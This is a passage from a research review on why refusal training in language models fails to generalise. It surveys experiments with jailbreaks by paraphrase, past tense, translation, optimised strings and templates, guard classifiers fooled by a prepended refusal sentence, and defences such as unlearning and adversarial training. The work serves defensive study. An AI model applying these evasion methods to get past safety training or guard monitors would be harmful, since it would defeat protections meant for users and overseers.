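If similarity between prompts depends on the model, its activations might be a better guide than wording to what the safety data covers. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 published attacks and recorded how Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with weak safety training, represented each one in a middle layer. The representations of prompts from different attacks overlapped heavily, so a set that looks varied to a person may be repetitive for the model.

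They then selected training prompts that were as spread out as possible. They reduced each prompt's activations to 25 numbers, which kept 73% of the variation, and repeatedly added the prompt that was farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. For comparison, they drew prompts at random from the same pool. They paired each chosen prompt with a stock refusal and included twice as many harmless examples in each training set.

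The table shows how many prompts the fine-tuned models explicitly refused in two tests of 2,000 jailbreak prompts. One test was WildJailbreak, and the other combined two to five jailbreak tactics in each prompt.

| Jailbreak examples | WildJailbreak, spread out | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, spread out | Combined tactics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
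| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The spread-out sets did better in all 12 comparisons, but by at most 1.85 percentage points (498 refusals against 461). If those two results came from independent samples of prompts, the margin of error on their difference would be about 2.6 points. The models answered the same prompts, which reduces that source of error. But the table gives a single result for each set, without repeated runs or error bars, and a different random draw of 100 examples could easily have changed the comparison set's result. The 12 comparisons are also not independent, because both tests used the same fine-tuned models and a larger spread-out set normally contains the smaller ones.

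The number of examples mattered much more than how they were chosen. Doubling a random set from 50 to 100 examples added 336 refusals on WildJailbreak and 736 on the combined tactics. A model trained on 80 spread-out examples refused the same number of WildJailbreak prompts as one trained on 90 random examples. On the combined tactics, spreading the examples out helped less than adding three random ones.

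However, adding examples may increase refusals for reasons other than better coverage. Going from 50 to 60 random examples tripled the refusals on WildJailbreak, from 125 to 376, while the next ten examples added only three refusals. Ten random prompts are unlikely to have covered enough new kinds of attack to explain that jump. The model may have refused more because it received more training, or because refusing had become its usual response.

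Kang and colleagues conclude that selecting examples by activations is better than selecting them by human categories of attack. Their safety experiment doesn't test this, because it compares the spread-out sets only with randomly chosen ones, not with a set balanced across the 32 attacks. Even with 100 examples chosen by activations, the model refused only a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts.

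### Swapping 200 examples

Another experiment kept the number of examples fixed and changed their subject matter. In *StealthGraph*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, then fine-tuned copies, each on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. Some copies learned from public sets of general requests, either AdvBench or Do-Not-Answer. Others learned from new requests about medicine, finance, law and education. The researchers wrote these with the help of a language model, first explicitly and then in an indirect form that hides the harmful aim behind specialist knowledge.

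The table shows the attack success rate for each combination of training and test set. CatQA and HEx-PHI are public sets of general harmful requests. The last row covers only indirect requests to which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already given harmful answers.

| Test requests | No safety examples | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer | Explicit specialist | Indirect specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 65.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
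| HEx-PHI | 77.0% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| Explicit specialist | 81.0% | 11.0% | 36.5% | – | 20.5% |
| Indirect specialist | 79.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.5% | – |
| Indirect, already successful | 90.0% | 55.5% | 66.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |

Refusal spread easily to new topics when the harm was explicit. After the model was trained on 200 general requests from AdvBench, the success rate of explicit specialist requests fell from 81.0% to 11.0%. Refusal spread less well to indirect wording, where more than half of the hardest requests still succeeded. The coverage explanation predicts roughly this pattern, with failures concentrated on requests whose form differs from that of the training examples.

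But the explicit specialist examples also cut success on the hardest indirect requests to 25.0%, although none of the examples used indirect wording. They apparently helped the model recognise reworded requests on the same subject. Some of this benefit may come from overlap between the sets, because the researchers produced the indirect requests by rewriting explicit ones. The 12.0% for a model trained on indirect requests may also partly reflect overlap, since the hardest requests were selected from the indirect ones.

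The results also depend on which 200 examples a developer picks. A model trained on examples from Do-Not-Answer was more than three times as likely to answer explicit specialist requests as one trained on examples from AdvBench. Both sets were the same size and covered general subjects, so neither size nor subject can explain the difference. Training on indirect examples was not a complete solution, because it protected against explicit specialist requests less well than training on AdvBench did.

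Each figure comes from one fine-tuned model. Zheng and colleagues used 200 requests when they compared existing models. If each test here used the same number, the margin of error would be up to about 7 percentage points, enough to obscure the smaller differences but not the main pattern. All the safety sets lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by similar amounts, from 49.75 to between 42.7 and 43.6.

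### Adding languages

Language coverage is relatively easy to measure because anyone can check which languages a training set includes. Most public safety data is in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) explain that safety data in other languages is hard to produce because native speakers are expensive to recruit and language models often refuse to translate harmful requests.

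One pipeline for translating harmful requests uses a language model to replace the harmful words with labelled slots, translate the harmless template that remains, and fill the slots again in the new language. Filling them with harmless terms instead gives a matching request that a model should answer. Some versions also use local groups, events or institutions, which a plain translation of an English request would leave out.

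The researchers turned 2,500 English requests from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They set aside 500 of the requests, along with every prompt derived from them, for testing. The training prompts therefore derive from only 2,000 requests, and they extend coverage across languages and local references much more than across kinds of harm.

According to Neuwinger and colleagues, training on this data improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests. These results support the claim that new examples help in the region where a developer adds them. A stricter test would use languages missing from the added data, because the coverage explanation also predicts some benefit for related requests. The researchers' separate HarmBench test set allows this comparison because it covers 60 languages, at least 16 more than the training data.

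In their tests of existing models, translating harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers for one model and lowered it for another. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, from the family whose safety data comes from three English-language sets, gave harmful answers to none of the 200 English HarmBench requests but to an average of 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the requests in English and 5.3% in translation. If English dominates safety training for both models, something besides the amount of safety data in a language must also affect how often a model refuses in it.

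The harmless requests in the new data also need care. In one study, fluent speakers who worked on safety agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some answers to requests labeled harmless could therefore teach a model to help with requests that people consider harmful.

### A missing combination in the data for guard models

An audit can sometimes match a particular gap in the training data to a particular failure. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two widely used training sets for *guard models*, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts or answers. They looked for harmful answers that contained a refusal, such as one that apologises, declines, and then gives the harmful information anyway.

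WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 43,074 examples with harmful prompts (0.26%) combine a refusal with a harmful answer. Such combinations are rare because developers usually collect safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models without safety training. A guard model can therefore label almost all the training data correctly by treating refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe.

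To test whether guards had learned this shortcut, the researchers added a short refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and, as a control, three neutral ones. The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one added sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
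|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The guards trained on the two audited sets failed on the combination that was missing from their data, and the effect grew as the refusal became more complete. An apology alone changed WildGuard's verdict for 7.12% of the harmful answers, an apology with a partial refusal for 16.01%, and the complete sentence for 37.72%. A fragment of the same sentence that contained no refusal did not change any verdicts.

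Aegis2 seems to have avoided the problem without adding the missing combination. Its developers included 5,200 extra safe answers, many of which explained the harm, offered other help or redirected the conversation instead of simply refusing. Because safe answers in this data don't all sound like refusals, the shortcut is less useful during training. A developer may be able to fix a gap by varying the examples around it, even if examples from the gap are scarce.

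The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the guards also differ in size, design and other training. The smaller version of a guard was usually more vulnerable than the larger one, so data is not the only factor. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.39% to 3.44% without any new guard training data, by switching off a small number of internal components.

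This is a failure of classification rather than refusal, so it supports the coverage explanation only by analogy. It also affects how much we can trust the experiments with 150 models, because WildGuard was their main judge. Human labels on a sample of the models' answers still showed the difference between copies of one run and separate runs.

### Learning from harmful answers

Some safety training generalizes well beyond its examples. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned older models on HarmBench, attack success fell nearly as much on new prompts as on HarmBench itself. A more detailed experiment suggests that the range of prompts matters less when a model learns from harmful answers as well as refusals.

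Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, took 100 plain requests from HarmBench and wrote a refusal and a harmful answer for each with the help of other models. They included no jailbreaks. One copy of each model learned only to give the refusals. Other copies went through unlearning, which also makes the harmful answers less likely. In one version, the loss for a harmful answer is

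−log σ(−β log(P_new / P_old)),

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities of that answer under the model in training and the original model, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss is large while the answer remains about as likely as before. It approaches zero once the answer has become much less likely, so training stops pushing. The researchers combined this with training on the refusals and on harmless conversations, which keep the model useful.

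They tested the models on the same 100 requests and on 100 others from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates for Mistral 7B. The untreated model had extra training only on the harmless conversations.

| Attack | Untreated, new requests | Refusals only, trained requests | Refusals only, new requests | Unlearning, trained requests | Unlearning, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
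| Hand-written templates | 74.2% | 23.2% | 27.3% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Optimised strings | 87.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Repeated rewording | 73.0% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Supplied opening | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on refusals alone transferred well across topics. For every attack, the results for new requests were close to those for the trained ones. But repeated rewording and optimised strings still worked, even on requests the model had been trained to refuse. The model was therefore vulnerable to the form of the prompts rather than their topics, which fits the idea that models fail to refuse a request when its wording is unfamiliar.

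Unlearning protected the model against those forms without any examples of them. On new requests, the success rate of optimised strings fell to 5.0%, and that of hand-written templates to 1.7%. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the success rate of templates on new requests was 67.8% without treatment, 54.3% after training on refusals and 0.8% after unlearning. Even if these attacks were possible because the training data lacked certain kinds of prompt, a developer evidently doesn't have to supply each kind to stop them.

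Zhang and colleagues explain this by similarities between harmful answers. Jailbreak prompts can look very different, but the harmful answers they are meant to produce share phrases, steps and patterns, and tend to cluster in the model's activations. Making some of these answers less likely affects others nearby. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For harmful answers to new requests, Mistral's perplexity was 1.84 without treatment and 1.96 after training on refusals, but about 763,000 after unlearning. Once a harmful answer had begun, training on refusals left the rest almost as likely as before, which also fits the rival explanation that such training is shallow.

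In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, unlearning hardly transferred even to synonyms. The two experiments differ in many ways, but transfer may have been weaker here because the artificial answers were coded strings of symbols, without the common phrases and steps that link harmful answers in ordinary language. The new HarmBench requests also came from the same collection as the trained ones, so they may have been easier to generalize to than requests from elsewhere.

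Unlearning raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2.8% to 7.2% for Mistral and from 4.0% to 29.6% for Llama. Another method, which changes the activations for harmful answers, made Llama about as resistant to jailbreaks, but with an over-refusal rate of only 5.2%.

Repeated rewording remained the most successful attack after unlearning. Many of the remaining failures involved open-ended requests, such as one for a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. Answers to such requests can draw on many different facts and arguments, so they have less in common with the harmful answers in the training set. Broad coverage may still matter for this kind of training, but mainly coverage of harmful answers.

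## Tests of finished models on reworded, translated and noisy requests

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still change requests that it refuses and count how many it then answers. These tests include the large commercial models that the training experiments mostly left out. But the testers usually don't know which requests the safety training contained.

### A few characters

The smallest changes affect only spelling. Hughes and colleagues tested random character changes using up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the success of these changes is weak evidence of how one ordinary typo affects refusal.

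Most work on realistic typing errors does not measure refusals. *PL-Guard* (2025) added typing errors, scanning errors and swapped characters to 900 Polish texts, but used them to test guard models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing errors on keyboards for several languages and found that they lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, in large models as well as small ones. This matters for refusals because a model that misreads a harmless question may misread a harmful one too. The coverage explanation applies only if the model understands the noisy request and still fails to refuse it, so a fair test would add the same noise to harmless questions and check whether the model answers them correctly.

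### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They tried 20 rewrites per request, at a temperature of 1, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. They repeated the test with the future tense. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

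| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repeated attempts account for part of the rise, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 88% to 65% when Llama 3 70B was the judge.

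It is debatable whether these rewrites keep the harmful meaning. Jain and colleagues, for example, treated a request for the history of bombs as harmless. Putting requests in the past tense worked best where general knowledge would answer them, as with hacking and fraud. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that those requests contain more words that signal harm. When o1-preview answered, the summary of its reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful but acceptable because it was historical. Many of its answers were too general to help an attacker much. A model could behave this way because it has learned, correctly, that most questions about history are harmless.

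Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether adding the missing past-tense examples to training would help. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They also mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

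| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The failures almost disappeared, even on requests that were not in the fine-tuning data. But with a 5% share of refusals, the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on the same number of present-tense refusals, so some of the gain may come from extra refusal training of any kind. General caution probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since the mixture with 2% refusals cut attack success by 50 percentage points and raised over-refusal by only three. The harmless test set also didn't focus on questions about the past, where a model trained this way seems most likely to over-refuse.

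In late 2025, changing a request's tense still affected how often models answered safely. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put 60 requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and Hausa, using the present, past and future tense, and collected one answer for each version. The models gave safe answers to 40.0% of requests in the present tense, 15.6% in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. For GPT-5.1 in English, the share of safe answers fell from 61.7% in the present tense to 16.7% in the past tense.

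We can't tell from these figures whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2024, because the models already answered most of the present-tense requests. The set included requests about exam cheating and tax evasion, which developers may not have trained the models to refuse consistently. The different starting point also explains why future-tense rewrites seem to have switched from weakening refusals to strengthening them. In 2024 the models refused nearly all the direct requests, so no rewrite could have made them much safer.

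A more recent hint comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. In long conversations about violent extremism, the model was slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

### Rewording in ordinary language

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts that, unlike most jailbreaks, were not written to get past a refusal. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, they had language models write about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions, without telling them to evade refusal or giving them feedback from the model under test. The related questions often added details to the original request,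 so they changed more than the wording.

The table shows the share of requests for which at least one version, or at least ten versions, got a harmful answer. The models ran at temperature zero, except for the 100 repeats of the original request, which used 0.5.

| Model | Original, once | Original, 100 times | Paraphrases, at least 1 | Paraphrases, at least 10 | Related questions, at least 1 | Related questions, at least 10 |
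|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 67% | 38% | 89% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 53% | 24% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 3% | 68% | 33% | 89% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 40% | 92% | 84% | 99% | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 50% | 88% | 80% | 96% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 97% | 79% |

The columns for at least ten harmful answers are more reliable, because a judge's false alarms add up over 1,000 attempts. By this stricter count, paraphrases still drew harmful answers from GPT-4o on 38% of the requests, though it had refused every original. But its refusals held for the great majority of rewordings. On average, 22 of 1,000 paraphrases and 36 of 1,000 related questions got a harmful answer.

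Addepalli and colleagues also found that the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell when they counted only questions closer in meaning to the original. The coverage explanation predicts this if the original questions resemble the safety examples. However, a stricter similarity limit also leaves fewer questions to try, which by itself lowers the success rate.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test, with only one attempt per wording, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. In the 20 comparisons between a changed form and the original, the rate of harmful answers showed only one statistically significant rise, from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini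 in Chinese. It fell significantly in five other comparisons.

Yet for between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests, depending on the model, a model that handled the original safely gave a harmful answer to another form of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the originals, but to 27.8% of requests in at least one of the five forms. Chance variation in the answers doesn't explain this, because no request changed from safe to harmful when the researchers sent the originals to two of the models five times at temperature zero.

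This fits poorly with a simple version of the coverage explanation. If the standard English wording were the best covered, models should have done worse on the other forms on average, and they mostly didn't. Failures depended on the combination of request and wording, much as Chang and colleagues found for jailbreak templates. The same changes also made the models refuse 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts that they had answered in the original wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) similarly describes models accepting one phrasing and refusing a close paraphrase in a set of 10,000 harmless prompts. Sparse examples on both sides of the line between harmful and harmless could cause both kinds of error, but so could a general sensitivity to wording unrelated to safety data.

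Failures are also concentrated in certain requests. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, mostly about malicious software, and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o still refused 95.6% of the rewordings and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but at least one rewording got full or partial help for 27.7% of GPT-4o's prompts and 31.8% of GPT-4.1's. If GPT-4o's failures had been spread evenly and independently, about 67% of its prompts would have failed at least once. The models failed most often on requests for the text of ransom notes (16.0% and 24.0% of rewordings) and never on requests for malware code. This may be because safety data contains more examples about code, or because a ransom note looks more like an ordinary letter. Some rewordings also asked for less detail, so a partial answer to them may have been less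 harmful than the one first requested.

### Other languages

Translating a request can change every character while keeping its meaning. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported a 79% success rate against GPT-4 with requests translated into languages that have little training text. In recent tests, the strongest models show a much smaller gap between languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on 670 English prompts with scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set than on the English set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. A quarter of the four-language set is in English, so the gap for the other three languages is about a third wider than these differences suggest.

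There is other evidence that the gap has narrowed. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translation alone no longer works well against the commercial models covered in the paper. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that protections in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, with the weakest results for jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and to 99.53% with the one used on Anthropic's site. Anthropic pools seven languages in these figures, so they can't show differences between languages.

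Smaller open models also refuse harmful requests far less often in languages that are rare on the web. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages, with one answer per prompt. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The average refusal rate was 87.9% in languages with more than 1% of the pages, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%. Qwen's rate fell the most, from 85.6% in the first group to 28.8% in the last, and Gemma's fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%.

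A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in five other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. In Aziz and colleagues' test, the same model failed to refuse 67.5% of harmful prompts in the languages with the least web text. The two tests used different prompts and languages, but part of the gap between these rates probably comes from answers that neither refuse nor help.

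A model may refuse less often in a language because its safety data lack examples in that language, or because it understands the language too poorly to notice the harm. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations in the ten languages with the most web text, then measured how far each prompt's activations extended along it. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model usually answered both. A complete failure to recognise harm therefore can't explain many of the missing refusals.

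But harmful prompts in languages with little web text scored lower than those in the other groups. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, Qwen refused more of these prompts, though it needed a larger addition than for languages with more text. The signal seems to be present but often too weak to trigger a refusal. The model may understand these languages less well, or safety training may have set the threshold for refusal on prompts in English and a few other languages. An earlier test of such directions in 14 languages included few with little text, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) questions whether its results for Yoruba apply to others. Aziz and colleagues partly address that objection by including six languages in the lowest group.

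A model may even be safer when it understands a request very poorly, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was when it couldn't read encoded requests. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, attacks on an Olmo model succeeded 6.5% of the time in Amharic but 47.9% of the time in Czech, which has far more text online. Training on their multilingual safety data also lowered the success rates in languages the data left out, as the coverage explanation predicts for related requests. In Basque, one of those languages, the rate fell from 22.1% to zero on one model and from 22.0% to 4.9% on another.

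A change of language can also affect models from different developers in opposite ways. In Said and Sani's tests, the share of requests that GPT-5.1 answered safely fell from 45.4% in English to 30.8% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5's share rose from 37.1% to 44.6%. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more when it is unsure what a request means.

### The circular argument about missing examples

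Most developers don't publish their safety data, so researchers often infer what it contains from the model's behaviour. Addepalli and colleagues reason that GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 may have been trained on the JailbreakBench requests, because these models refuse them, and that the three weaker models probably weren't trained on the full set, because they answer many of the requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that models fail to refuse past-tense requests because these are unlike the refusal examples in training, but they couldn't see those examples. If researchers use a model's refusals to judge which prompts its training covered, no result could count against the claim that gaps in coverage cause the failures.

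The fine-tuning experiment shows that a developer can repair the failure by training on the failed prompts, but it doesn't show what caused the failure. New past-tense refusals would probably help whether the original data contained no such examples or contained some that a much larger number of harmless history questions outweighed.

Language is a partial exception, because Aziz and colleagues could group languages by their share of web text without looking at refusals. But that share is a proxy for pretraining data. A language with little web text probably also has few safety examples, so scarce pretraining data and scarce safety examples would predict the same pattern. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) concludes that separating the two explanations would require training information for each language and controlled changes to each stage of training.

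The safety prompts for Olmo 3 are public, so a researcher could properly test whether missing examples explain these failures. The researcher could count the harmful requests in the past tense and the harmless history questions that the model learned to answer, then measure how far each test request is from its nearest refusal example and check whether that distance predicts failure among equally harmful requests. Applying the same changes to harmless requests would show whether the model still understood them. If Olmo 3 failed on past-tense requests despite having been trained on many refusals of such requests, missing examples would be a poor explanation.

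Researchers could make predictions about closed models before testing them. They could base these on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that refusal carries over between languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, but not between tenses because it represents those differently. They could measure this similarity in open models for a dozen untested changes of grammar and wording, then publish a ranking from most to least likely to get past refusal before trying the changes on commercial models. The ranking would have to include changes that are expected not to get past refusal, since a list of expected failures alone could look accurate on any model that fails often.

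## Trials of defences that change the training

A developer who can't predict which changes will get past a model's refusals can search for them during training. *Adversarial training* does this by training the model on inputs altered to make its current version fail. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, and several teams have since adapted it to refusal. Other methods keep the same prompts and change how the model represents harm, or which answers earn a reward. Comparing these methods helps test the coverage explanation, because some add new kinds of prompt to the training data while others get more protection from the same examples.

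### Searching for the worst perturbation

Ordinary safety training lowers the model's average loss on its examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ the average over requests x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ].

Here θ is the model's weights and δ is a perturbation from a permitted set. The loss L is high when the model is likely to answer the harmful request and low when it is likely to refuse. The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent form with a safety score in place of the loss.

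R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), published with HarmBench in 2024, runs the inner search over text. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained Mistral 7B this way and listed their settings, so one training step is easy to follow. The program keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with optimised strings attached. It picks eight of them and improves their strings in five rounds, testing up to 512 variants per round against the current model. It then computes the loss

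L = L_clean + 0.5 L_away + 0.5 L_toward.

L_clean is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations. L_toward falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely, and L_away falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. For a harmful token with probability p, L_away is −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 90% and 0.69 when p is 50%. Tokens with a probability below about 0.7% add nothing, so L_away stops affecting training once the harmful answer is unlikely. The program then updates the weights and begins the next step. Every 50 steps it also resets a fifth of the pool.

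The search uses nearly all of the computing time. Yu and colleagues count 2,566 forward passes (runs of the model on a text) and six backward passes (which compute gradients) for each R2D2 update, and five rounds of 512 variants account for 2,560 of the forward passes. The search is slow because text comes in whole tokens. A gradient shows how the loss responds to a slight change in a number, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the gradient predicts its effect poorly and the program has to run the model on each variant.

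R2D2 extends the coverage of the training data only to plain requests with an optimised string. It adds no new topics, languages or ordinary rewordings.

### A perfect score from refusing everything

Lan and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and tested every copy with the same set of optimised strings, made in advance. For three of the copies, they also optimised new strings for each one. To check for side effects, they measured how many harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and three people rated its answers to 60 other harmless prompts.

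| Training step | Attack success, replayed strings | Attack success, new strings | XSTest prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | – | 100% | – |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

At step 50, no attack worked, but the model also refused every XSTest prompt and gave no helpful answers. As it became more useful, the attacks began to work again. Testing with replayed strings greatly underestimated the problem, because new strings succeeded almost 12 times as often as replayed ones at step 250 and more than twice as often at step 500.

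A second test suggests that the model's resistance and its over-refusal were closely linked. When the researchers removed three directions from the activations at one layer of the step-500 model, none of the replayed strings worked any longer. But XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, and clearly helpful answers fell from 25.0% to 3.3%.

These results come from one training run of one model. For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained a copy on ordinary conversations only, and the replayed strings succeeded on it 57.8% of the time at step 500. They did not train a copy on plain refusals, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the search for strings helped beyond ordinary safety training.

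### Perturbing activations instead of text

Embeddings and activations can change by tiny amounts, so a program can follow the gradient directly. *Continuous adversarial training* (CAT) perturbs the prompt's embeddings. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) perturbs the activations in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to resist the change. Both need about 11 forward and 11 backward passes per update. They make refusal more stable around the existing prompts without adding new ones. However, the perturbations may not match anything a person could type, and a translation or thorough rewording may move the activations further than the perturbations did in training.

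Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, avoids the search by removing the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests and training the model to refuse without it. Training changes this direction, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Each update takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass.

They chose this direction because jailbreaks seem to weaken it. Four published attacks, including optimised strings and hand-written templates, all shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset them along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't prove that jailbreaks work only by weakening the direction. In earlier experiments, adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests too, so restoring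 it might block an attack that works in some other way.

The table shows their results for Mistral 7B Instruct. The first four columns of results are attack success rates, and the last is the share of 100 harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not answer.

| Training | Optimised strings | Repeated rewording | Hand-written templates | Refusal direction removed | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
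| None added | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 7.6% |
| Plain refusals | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 20.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 16.4% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 11.6% |

Training on plain refusals and training with ReFAT used the same 5,000 harmful requests, which makes this comparison the most informative for the coverage explanation. Compared with training on plain refusals, ReFAT halved the success rate of repeated rewording and cut that of optimised strings by more than two-thirds, with no new prompts and no increase in over-refusal. Some failures on unfamiliar wording must therefore depend on how the model learned from its examples as well as on which examples it had.

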